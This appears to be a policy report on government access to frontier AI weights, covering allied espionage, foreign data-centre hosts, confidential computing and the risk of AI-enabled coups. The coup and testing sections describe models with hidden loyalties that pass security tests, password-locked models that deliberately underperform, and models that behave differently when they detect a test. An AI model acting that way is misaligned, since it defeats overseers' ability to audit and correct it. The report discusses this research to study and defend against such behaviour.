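Section 4(f) of NSPM-11 orders "joint AI data and model exchanges" but does not mention foreign governments. It told the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of war and energy, and the NSA's director to start the exchanges by 3 October 2026, for uses common to the "national security enterprise". The White House defines that enterprise as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Allies appear in section 4(e), which has the State Department plan how to share findings about threatening foreign AI.

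The memo does not define an exchange. Agencies might copy weights from one secure network to another, or they might all send requests to one shared system, which would create far fewer copies. Either way, Section 2(b) encourages wide use by requiring agencies to make the AI they customise or build available across the enterprise where possible. If a lab agreed to supply one agency, several others could ask for the same model.

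The exchanges could still bring a model closer to allies indirectly. The NSA helps to run them and is also the American partner in UKUSA, so a model that began at the Energy Department could end up at the agency with the closest foreign ties, where allied staff may work. Giving GCHQ a copy would still require a separate decision.

### How friendly services recruit insiders

People can carry secrets between allies even without an agreement to share them. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation, and American security officers relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. He was one of the spies there who passed the bomb's design to Moscow. Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, had moved from Australian intelligence to an American contractor. A lab takes a similar risk when it accepts an ally's clearance instead of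 doing its own checks.

An ally can also recruit insiders itself. An intelligence officer posing as a science attaché or an investor might meet a researcher at a conference and ask for an opinion on some published work. A paid consulting job could follow, and then a request for something internal. The early steps would look ordinary, because lab employees already meet allied officials to discuss testing and regulation. An employee who would report a lunch invitation from a Russian diplomat might not think to report one from a French diplomat.

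Working for a friendly state also gives a recruit an excuse for spying. Robert Kim, a US Navy analyst born in South Korea, passed secret documents to a South Korean naval attaché in 1996. He was not paid and said he wanted to help an ally.

A recruiter may falsely claim to work for a friendly service. In 2009 an FBI agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer approached Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had held high-level clearances. Nozette agreed to sell secrets and later received a 13-year prison sentence. Israel had no part in the operation. A hostile service could use the same trick on a lab employee.

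Jonathan Pollard is the best-known American who spied for an ally. He was a civilian analyst for US Navy intelligence who offered his help to an Israeli air force officer in 1984. An Israeli scientific intelligence office took him on and paid him $1,500 a month, later $2,500. For over a year he carried classified documents out of his workplace so that his handlers could copy them. The FBI arrested him in November 1985, after guards at the Israeli embassy turned him away, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

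Israel was already receiving a lot of American intelligence when it recruited Pollard. In 1987 a CIA damage assessment found that his handlers mainly wanted material on Arab states, Pakistan and Soviet weapons, and showed no interest in American military plans. They used him to fill gaps in what Washington chose to share. An ally that could use an American model but not obtain its weights might have a similar motive.

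Israel at first called the affair an unauthorised operation, and acknowledged Pollard as its agent only in 1998. American officials complained that Israel had returned only a fraction of the documents. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1999 that some of these officials believed part of the material had reached the Soviet Union. Israel denied this, and no public evidence has settled the question.

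Saudi Arabia's recruitment at Twitter is closer to an AI lab's situation. In 2014 and 2015 Saudi officials cultivated two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to get information about the government's critics. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Prosecutors said Alzabarah looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. According to a 2018 New York Times report, Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about him, and he flew to Saudi Arabia soon after the company confronted him. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent.

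### Is this a real risk for AI labs?

There is no confirmed public case of an allied service recruiting an employee of an AI lab. The closest is the OpenAI bugging case, which is unproven, and there is no public evidence that Saudi Arabia directed it.

The Twitter case shows that a friendly government will recruit employees of an American technology company when it wants something the company holds. An AI lab has more to offer such a government than Twitter did. American allies can usually buy advanced chips more easily than China can, so they could use stolen training techniques effectively. Model weights would be harder for an employee to take than those techniques.

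Most allies also have less reason than China to take the risk. They can buy access to the same models as everyone else, and they could lose American intelligence or weapons over a scandal. They would be more tempted if Washington kept the strongest models from them. The governments in the Pollard, Kim and Twitter cases were all outside the Five Eyes, which fits the idea that partners with less access have more reason to steal, but three cases are too few to show much.

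The lack of known cases at labs is only mildly reassuring. American prosecutors have publicised thefts linked to China, but a government that caught an ally recruiting at a lab might prefer to complain privately and send the officer home. The lab might hear only that an employee had resigned.

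## What can foreign host governments reach when labs build abroad?

Under its own law, a host government can reach a lab's buildings, equipment and local staff. Whether it can reach the model weights depends on whether a copy is on its territory and who controls the machines that hold it. The host could get lawful access through a local order, litigate against the lab for access in a local court, or have a technician covertly copy a server.

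### What a host state controls

A host government can stop a lab's work without learning anything about its models, most clearly by cutting off its electricity. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi could eventually draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the host cut the supply, the service would go down, but the stored weights would stay encrypted on their disks.

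A host can also apply pressure before a site opens. British grid officials told Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out AI chips, not to expect power for its site in Loughton, Essex, until the 2030s. The local council approved the site after the investment minister wrote urging it to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). A government could probably use the same influence to delay a permit.

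A host government can get closer to a lab's weights because the building, the staff and the lab's local company are subject to its laws. Police with a warrant can seize servers. Officials can question or prosecute local employees, or refuse to renew their visas. Courts can fine the local company until it cooperates. The host may also want a lasting means of access, as Britain did from Apple.

A lab might respond to a foreign order by saying that American law forbids it to comply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the export limits on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Limits like these would subject a lab to conflicting demands from two governments. A foreign judge might narrow the order for that reason, or fine the company anyway.

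### Where American developers are building

OpenAI announced Stargate data centres, its brand for very large AI sites, in the UAE, Norway and Britain during 2025. Only the first has gone ahead as planned. OpenAI paused the British project in April 2026, citing regulation and energy prices, and a week later it emerged that it would not rent directly from Nscale in Norway either, according to McCallion, in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*

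| Country | Project | Planned size | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate UAE, for OpenAI | 1 gigawatt (GW), within a 5 GW programme | Under construction, November 2026 |
| Norway | Nscale's Narvik site, for Microsoft | 230 megawatts (MW) | Under construction, September 2026 |
| UK | Stargate UK, for OpenAI | Up to 31,000 chips | Paused, April 2026 |
| UK | Nscale's Loughton site | 50 MW, expandable to 90 MW | Microsoft withdrew as main tenant |
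| Saudi Arabia | Sites run by Humain, a state-backed company | Over 6 GW | On schedule, according to Humain |
| India | Google's AI hub in Visakhapatnam | About 1 GW | Announced October 2025 |
| India | OpenAI's capacity from the Tata group | 100 MW, with room to grow | Announced February 2026 |

The Saudi figure comes from Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). xAI has said it will use 500 MW of Humain's capacity.

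At a research office, a host government can mainly reach the staff, their laptops and their knowledge of how to train models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ researchers in London. In India, OpenAI has an office in New Delhi and Anthropic has one in Bengaluru. An office doesn't need its own copy of the weights, because staff can work on machines in the United States over a secure connection. But if an employee can download weights remotely, the host could try to use that employee's account.

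### Stargate UAE and its landlord

The US and UAE governments unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025 under a bilateral technology agreement, and a consortium led by the Emirati AI company G42 would build it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 builds the first 1 GW cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Cisco supplies network security, according to an official Abu Dhabi statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. The research group Epoch AI reports in its data centre directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 probably owns the chips.

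Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A lab usually hopes that a commercial landlord would resist an improper request from the security services, or at least ask for paperwork. In Abu Dhabi, where G42 is the landlord, Sheikh Tahnoun could both make such a request and decide how G42 responds.

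Reuters reported in 2019 that former NSA staff had worked for Project Raven, an Emirati hacking operation that spied on dissidents, foreign officials and some Americans. RAND's warning about intelligence services that operate on their own soil seems to apply to the UAE, though Project Raven doesn't show that the country would steal from OpenAI.

No public statement identifies the models that will run at the site. According to the Abu Dhabi statement, the site will provide "low latency inferencing", or quick answers from trained models, which requires a copy of some model's weights on the premises. That model could be smaller than OpenAI's best. The first 200 MW were almost finished by October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction in November.

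The known American security terms are mostly about China. In return for Nvidia chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, The Straits Times reported. When the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 in November 2025, it said the company had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish them. From what is public, Washington seems to have treated the UAE as a place from which technology might leak. It is unclear whether any of the terms protect OpenAI's weights from G42 itself.

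War has made Stargate UAE more dependent on its host. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now plan to spread its later phases across the country, bury some buildings, and add missile interceptors and jamming equipment. They may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. These measures would protect the machines from Iran, but they would also bring Emirati forces closer to them and leave a lab with more buildings to watch.

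### Narvik and its many owners

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a site at Narvik, an Arctic port with plentiful hydropower, that would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were expected to own it equally. OpenAI wanted to lease about half of the capacity but never closed the deal, Quartz (2026) reported. Microsoft took that capacity instead, adding 30,000 chips to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

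OpenAI may still use the Narvik site. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, named OpenAI as a customer in September, perhaps because OpenAI can rent computing power from Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* lists Microsoft as the likely user and Nscale as the likely owner of the chips. Satellite images from July showed no working buildings, and Epoch AI projected 92 MW by the end of the year.

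When the Microsoft deal expanded in April, Nscale (2026) described Narvik as a project it would manage alone. In July, Nscale (2026) announced that a joint company, Nordscale, would run the facilities. Nscale would hold 51% and Nordkraft, a regional energy group, would hold 49%. Local municipalities and a Swedish utility own Nordkraft, which owns the region's power grid. Export Finance Norway, a state lender, also helped arrange the site's $790 million financing, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale USD790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026).

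Norwegian public bodies therefore have a stake in the operator, the wires and the debt. But town councils with shares in a power company are very different from an intelligence service, and nobody in Norway has Sheikh Tahnoun's combination of jobs. A more realistic worry is how many people will have a reason to be in the building. Nordscale plans to use local firms for cleaning, maintenance and specialist technical services, and any of their staff could be working for someone else, including a state other than Norway.

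Microsoft has not said which models it will run at Narvik. It sells access to OpenAI and Anthropic models through its cloud, so copies of either company's models could end up there. The United States has announced no security terms specific to the site. Norway was one of 18 close allies that got preferential treatment under the Biden administration's rules on exporting chips and model weights, but the Trump administration withdrew those rules in May 2025, before most of them took effect.

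### How encryption protects weights, and where it stops

A California lab that wants to run a model in a data center abroad can encrypt the weights before sending them, so anyone tapping the cable gets a scrambled file. This matters in Norway, whose foreign intelligence service can, with a court's approval, collect communications that cross the border. The weights stay encrypted on the site's disks, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. The lab can keep that key in the United States and send it only when a server needs to start the model.

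To run the model, the server has to decrypt the weights. The chips answer a question by multiplying numbers derived from it by the weights. There are ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. So the weights stay in the chips' memory in readable form for as long as the model runs, which could be months for a popular service.

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the memory that holds the model. They wouldn't have to search the whole building, because a single rack could hold the entire model. Each of the Nvidia GB300 chips intended for Abu Dhabi has 288 gigabytes of memory, and a standard rack has 72 chips. A two-terabyte model would fit on seven of them, with a few more needed for users' requests.

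Microsoft has faced this problem in the UAE before. After it invested in G42 in 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that nobody could yet encrypt weights while they were in use. He said Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a locked area inside the data centre for the chips and weights.

### What hardware-protected computing adds

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by hiding data from the person who runs the chip. The processor sets aside a protected area that the operating system can't read. It encrypts whatever it sends out to ordinary memory, using a key that never leaves the chip.

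The lab also needs to check that it is dealing with such a chip, through a process called attestation. Before the lab releases the key to the weights, the server sends a report of exactly which software it is running, signed with a secret that only a genuine chip should have. If the signature and the software are both right, the lab's key server sends the key into the protected area. If a local administrator changed the software to copy the weights, the report would change too, and the lab would refuse to send the key.

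Attestation works well against administrators and remote hackers, but much less well against an owner who can open the server. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device they built for less than $1,000. The device sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used these patterns to recover the signing secrets from Intel's protected servers. They could then forge attestation reports, including some that made unprotected Nvidia chips look protected. Intel and AMD say they don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks like this.

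A host with custody of the hardware could use the method without touching the running cluster. It could take one server to a workshop, extract the signing secret and use it to send the lab a false report. If the lab's key server accepted the report, it would send the key to a machine that the host could read. A lab can make this harder by accepting reports only from particular machines and by watching those machines on camera. But if the host's company bought and stored the chips before installation, the lab may not know what happened to them during that time.

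Hardware protections are improving. Nvidia puts its AI chips' main memory in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to tap than a server's removable memory. Nvidia also says its Vera Rubin systems, which Microsoft is due to get at Narvik, are the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. RAND's 2024 judgement that confidential computing wasn't ready may soon be out of date for remote attackers, but it is harder to protect against a state that owns the building.

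### What hosts fear from Washington

Host governments have their own reasons to distrust the arrangement. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries without frontier labs now depend on access that another government can take away in days. When Anthropic disabled its models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. French President Macron said publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

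They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny GPS to others in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

Hosts also worry that American authorities will read their data. Under the CLOUD Act, American courts can order an American company to hand over data it stores in Norway. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French approval.

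Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, among other things, that dependent states control the computers on which models run. This helps with price and with some kinds of data, but it doesn't prevent a cut-off if the model is American and the key needed to run it is in California. The lab's best protection against a host that might copy the weights is to release the key remotely and refuse it when something looks wrong, but Washington could also order the lab to refuse it for political reasons. To be sure of keeping access, a host would need a copy that runs without anyone's permission, and that is what the lab has most reason to withhold.

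Open models avoid this, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country has already downloaded, but they are still weaker than the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, on 41 software flaws. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so on about 20. China could also stop its companies from releasing the next version.

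### Would a host risk the investment?

Labs and their partners can reply that a host government would be foolish to steal from a lab it hosts, and for the UAE this is a serious argument. The first phase of the campus costs about $30 billion, and Epoch AI cites reported export agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The US government couldn't recall chips already delivered, but it could stop future deliveries. A stolen model might be out of date within a year or so, while the Emiratis hope the partnership will last for decades.

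The UAE can also buy much of what it wants. In November 2026 its state oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use AI in planning oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These incentives should deter open seizure, since everyone would see it and investors would leave. They deter covert copying less, because the UAE would lose the chips only if someone discovered the copying and was willing to report it. The CIA took a year to notice that hacking tools had been stolen from its own network, and OpenAI would have to detect a theft in a building that G42 built. Reporting a theft would also mean accusing a business partner that is its landlord, so OpenAI might prefer to accept a private apology and better security.

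The argument also depends on the host's leaders deciding calmly. A government that feared losing access in a war might decide that a copy was worth more than next year's chips, particularly if Washington had already threatened to stop the shipments. The investment does little to deter a single G42 technician from selling access to China, since he would be risking only his own job and freedom.

In Norway the incentives matter less, because the country's laws and its alliance with the United States would make theft by the state unlikely even without a data centre to protect. Microsoft could also move its work elsewhere more easily than OpenAI could leave Abu Dhabi, and tenants do leave. The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says* reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts. Nscale would therefore have a strong commercial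 reason to resist a secret request from any government, if it knew about it.

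## Could government access help a leader or faction seize power?

If a government had a frontier model, a president, an agency head or a small group of officials would control any particular copy, though people who argue for government access usually treat the government as a single actor. Whoever controlled a copy might use it in ways the law forbids. In the worst case, a leader would use it to take or keep power illegally.

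A leader or faction trying to seize power would probably get access to a model lawfully at first, under an ordinary contract, and break the law only in how they later used it. Access would be contested if a leader seized a model that the lab refused to supply, and covert if officials secretly altered a model. There is no public evidence that anyone in the US government has used an AI model to seize power.

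### Why a coup needs other people

The main study of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Davidson explained this reasoning in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starting with how coups work without AI.

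Soldiers remove the government in a military coup, while in an executive coup a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their own power, often by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks mature democracies resist military coups well and executive coups less well. Executive coups also matter more to AI labs, because the head of state is in charge of the agencies that ask for the labs' models.

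Coup plotters need a lot of cooperation. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and so back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing it. A minority of the army can succeed this way if everyone else stays quiet. Plotters also need cooperation to run the country afterwards, and Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with them.

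South Korea came close to an executive coup in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers entered the building and voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, credited the quick vote partly to the soldiers' reluctance and to the citizens who resisted.

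### How AI could replace that cooperation

A leader trying to seize power could use AI to replace people who might refuse to help. A president who wants to spy on opponents needs analysts and technicians, and has to give them a reason they can accept. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989. AI systems could do much of that work and would be less likely to object, which would leave fewer people to persuade and fewer who might leak. At the extreme, robots would replace soldiers. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that American troops are strongly loyal to the Constitution, but that current law might allow the military to program robots simply to obey the president.

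Officials might be able to conduct surveillance with ordinary access to a model, as long as it rarely refused. If it refused often, they would need a copy they could retrain. Nobody can yet replace a whole army or civil service with machines, but a leader might only need to replace the few teams most likely to object.

Someone could also train a model to have a hidden loyalty, so that it advances a particular person's interests while appearing to work normally. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Davidson thinks it could be enough for a tenth of the robots to have this loyalty if the rest did nothing in a crisis.

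Officials can't give a model a hidden loyalty through hosted use alone. Someone has to change the model, either at the lab or at an agency that can retrain its own copy. Because NSPM-11 encourages agencies to share customised AI, one altered version could spread to several of them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers deliberately built small test models with hidden loyalties and found that audits which only question a model from outside can miss them. There is no public evidence of a hidden loyalty in a model that a government uses.

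A faction with exclusive access to a model could gain an advantage without altering it or holding its weights, provided its opponents had nothing as good. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI that is better than any human at strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Such a model could help a leader through years of fighting the courts and the opposition. The faction would have to keep the capability from everyone else, through secrecy or restrictions on release.

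A LessWrong post, *The Coup That Arrived Early*, overstates its case when it argues that Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos Preview model already fits this description. Anthropic shared the model with many partners that have no common political aim, and it was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. The post is more convincing when it warns that institutions trying to prevent these dangers may accidentally reproduce them. If a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, the few who can use it have a capability that others cannot buy.

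| Route | Least access that could be enough | What else the plotters need | What custody of the weights adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing people who might refuse | Use of a model that rarely refuses | Machines that can do the work | Officials can train away refusals, and the lab may be unable to cut them off |
| Hidden loyalties | The power to retrain | Testers who miss the change | The lab may never see the altered copy |
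| Exclusive access | Use | Opponents with nothing comparable | Use can continue if the lab withdraws its service |

### Fewer thieves, fewer witnesses

Labs and governments protect model weights partly by limiting who has access to them, which also reduces the number of people who could notice misuse. Controls strict enough to stop Edward Snowden would have hindered a foreign spy at the NSA, but Americans would probably have waited longer to learn that the agency was collecting their phone records.

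Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines an extreme version of this trade-off, in which all Western AGI development moves into a single project. Davidson works at Forethought, so this paper is not an independent check on the coups study.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the best government protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require them to have it. Forethought therefore thinks it is unclear whether merging the projects would make theft less likely.

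It argues more confidently that merging the labs would concentrate power. Rival labs have the expertise to recognise wrongdoing at another lab, and a commercial reason to expose it. Without rivals, the leaders of a merged project could probably install hidden loyalties with less chance of getting caught. They would also have less reason to sell their best models, so the rest of society would fall further behind. And the project would work more closely with the White House, because the president would not have to divide his attention among several labs.

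Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. That guess could be wrong if, for example, the government can secure one project but not several. The answer also depends on how serious other risks are, such as AI escaping human control. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from that below 10%, which they say is lower than many estimates. Someone with a higher estimate might accept more concentration of power in return for tighter control.

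A better-designed project could do only safety tests and the first stage of training, then let several companies adapt the models and sell access to them. Forethought doubts that this would last. Companies share their models because they need customers to survive, while a government project would do so only under a policy that officials could reverse.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar view of the trade-off, although they worry mainly about losing control of AI. They rate a US national project as low-risk for misuse, such as terrorists building biological weapons, but high-risk for "bad lock-in", which includes lasting authoritarian rule. They rate today's lightly regulated private development as high-risk for misuse and medium-risk for lock-in. These ratings are their own judgements, and they would choose an international halt over either arrangement.

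Some security measures avoid the trade-off. Requiring two people to approve any copying or retraining of a model hinders both spies and officials acting alone, but it is much less effective against a president who appoints both approvers.

### Does the lack of precedent matter?

Precise forecasts are hard to trust because nobody has carried out a coup with AI, and coups of any kind are very rare in robust democracies. The show notes to an interview with Davidson, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give an estimate of 10% over the next 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35% a year, but Davidson's argument implies that the risk is lower now and would rise as AI became able to replace officials and soldiers.

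The record on executive coups is less comforting. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, just over a quarter of the world's people now live in democracies, down from almost half in 2016. Much of that fall probably comes from India, which some researchers who rate democracies have reclassified as an autocracy. The essay also reports that twice as many countries are moving towards autocracy as towards democracy, a figure that India's large population doesn't affect.

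Past failures are also a weak guide, since many coups failed for lack of the cooperation that AI could replace.

### Could a company seize power instead?

Like Aschenbrenner, Davidson and his co-authors fear that an AI company's chief executive could overthrow the government. A company's leaders are in the best position to build a hidden loyalty into a model, because their staff train it. An agency that installed the model on its own network would install the loyalty too.

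The risk that one company could come to dominate is a strong reason for officials to inspect models, but a much weaker reason for them to have sole control. Forethought suggests other ways to prevent it. Regulators could oversee how the company trains and uses its AI, and require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Selling weights would create more copies for spies to steal, though of weaker models.

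Seizing power would be harder for a company than for a president, because a company has no army or police force. A lab's chief executive and a president could also work together, with the executive supplying a loyal model and the president supplying legal authority and soldiers. The lab's right to refuse improper requests would then offer no protection, because the person entitled to refuse would be part of the plot.

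### Would courts and Congress stop it?

American law forbids most of what a plotter would need to do. Soldiers must disobey clearly illegal orders, courts can block the president's actions, and Congress controls federal spending and can remove him from office. In the Anthropic dispute, a judge ruled against the Pentagon while the president was publicly attacking the company.

These checks work best when someone can see the abuse. Understanding AI describes two very different kinds of misconduct that came to light after Snowden's leaks. In the first, some NSA employees used surveillance powers to spy on people they were romantically interested in. The agency said such cases were very rare and that it had fired those responsible. These employees had exceeded their authority, and the agency had its own reasons to punish them.

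The collection of phone records was harder to stop because officials believed they had the authority. A secret court approved it, and the administration kept congressional leaders informed. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. He replied, "No sir, not wittingly." Three months later, documents leaked by Snowden showed that it did.

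The officials were trying to catch terrorists, not to stay in office, so the case falls well short of a power grab. Critics worried more that a later leader with fewer scruples could inherit the surveillance tools and use them without having to ask anyone to build them. A model that an agency had retrained to stop refusing requests would carry the same risk, even if the agency had good reasons for retraining it.

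Criminal law may also deter a president less than it deters his staff. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Subordinates don't share that immunity, so fear of prison gives them, unlike an AI system, a reason to refuse illegal orders. But a president could pardon them for federal crimes.

### What NSPM-11 promises

Besides its commitment on unlawful surveillance, Section 2(d) of NSPM-11 bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or embed ideological bias. The White House also makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting these obligations "at every level of command". A plot to spy on the president's opponents would almost certainly violate this section.

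In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties without telling agencies how to protect them. President Biden's earlier memorandum came with a detailed framework that banned certain uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

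EPIC published its criticism four days after Trump signed the memo, before some of the details were due. Section 3(c) gave officials until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on how agencies should govern AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The policy should follow the rules for other federal systems as closely as is appropriate, so it could restore some of what EPIC said was lost. But the memo also ordered a classified annex by the same date, and outsiders can't judge whether secret rules strengthen or weaken the public promises.

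EPIC also objected that the White House referred to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". American privacy protections cover many noncitizens, including permanent residents. A presidential memo can't take those rights away, and Section 7 requires agencies to carry it out consistently with the law. But an agency analyst might still read the wording as permission to take less care with the data of noncitizens, many of whom work at AI labs.

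Under the memo, responsibility runs up the chain of command to the president, which is a larger weakness given the danger of an executive coup. This could help catch a rogue analyst or a faction in one agency, but it offers little protection if the president is the one breaking the law. The White House defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", but it doesn't say that an AI system should refuse an unlawful order. Because of Section 2(c), a lab that discovered the abuse might also have no technical means of stopping it.

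Part of the memo does fit the advice in *AI-Enabled Coups*. The White House wants agencies to buy models from several suppliers, mainly so that no single company can hold up their work. The paper recommends the same for critical systems, because a hidden loyalty in one supplier's model would then affect fewer of those systems.

Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are more sympathetic to the memo than EPIC is. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He agrees that humans in the chain of command should answer for military AI, but warns that this works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. He doubts that others trust this White House to do so.

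Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for testing, while Trump's approach brings the testing inside the national security agencies. If he is right, fewer outsiders could spot an altered model. He also thinks the memo, NSPM-11, leaves open who decides what counts as lawful surveillance, and he wants Congress to write the ban into law. A statute would be harder to discard than a memo. Trump revoked Biden's framework with a signature after about 19 months, and the next president could do the same to NSPM-11.

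## Can governments test and oversee models without holding the weights?

Governments can test and oversee models for most purposes without holding the weights. A developer can let government testers question a model, switch off its safeguards, retrain it and examine its inner workings, all on the developer's own machines. Testers usually get less access than this, because the developer decides how much to give and for how long.

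Governments today test models lawfully and with the lab's agreement. Access would also be lawful under a law that required labs to hand over their weights, though a lab could contest that law in court. Access would be covert if a tester secretly copied or kept more than the agreement allowed.

### What testers can find with each kind of access

Testers using the public interface send the model the same kinds of requests as any customer. This shows what the public can get the model to do, including with jailbreaks. It is a poor guide to what a thief could do with the weights, because refusals and filters hide some of the model's abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too little data, and that testers who wait for the public version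 can't warn anyone before release.

Testers can also miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 tries. They would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance. If the developer shows them the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

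Developers can instead give testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and turn off the separate filters that screen requests and answers. If this version can't write a working cyberattack, it most likely lacks the skill. Some developers also let testers read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which helps distinguish a refusal from a real failure.

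Testers can still underestimate a helpful-only model if they don't know how to draw out its abilities, or if it detects a test and behaves differently. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, raised the second worry about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that questioning a model from outside is also an unreliable way to find backdoors, which fits the earlier finding that such audits can miss hidden loyalties.

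Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples that the testers choose, can reveal abilities that the model doesn't normally show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good answers often restored the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning also shows what a thief could train a stolen copy to do.

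The developer can run this training on its own machines and delete the altered model afterwards. It still has to trust the testers, who could misuse the altered model or leak the methods they used to get past its safeguards.

Testers inspect a model's internals by looking at the numbers it produces while working out an answer, or by calculating how small changes would affect the result. To test the value of deeper access, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Because the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

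Developers can allow much of this inspection through a controlled connection or at their offices. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators, and even at the highest level the weights can stay on the developer's servers. Inspection still carries some risk of theft. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two old OpenAI models through the public interface for under $20. That layer is a small part of a model, but testers with deeper access might recover more.

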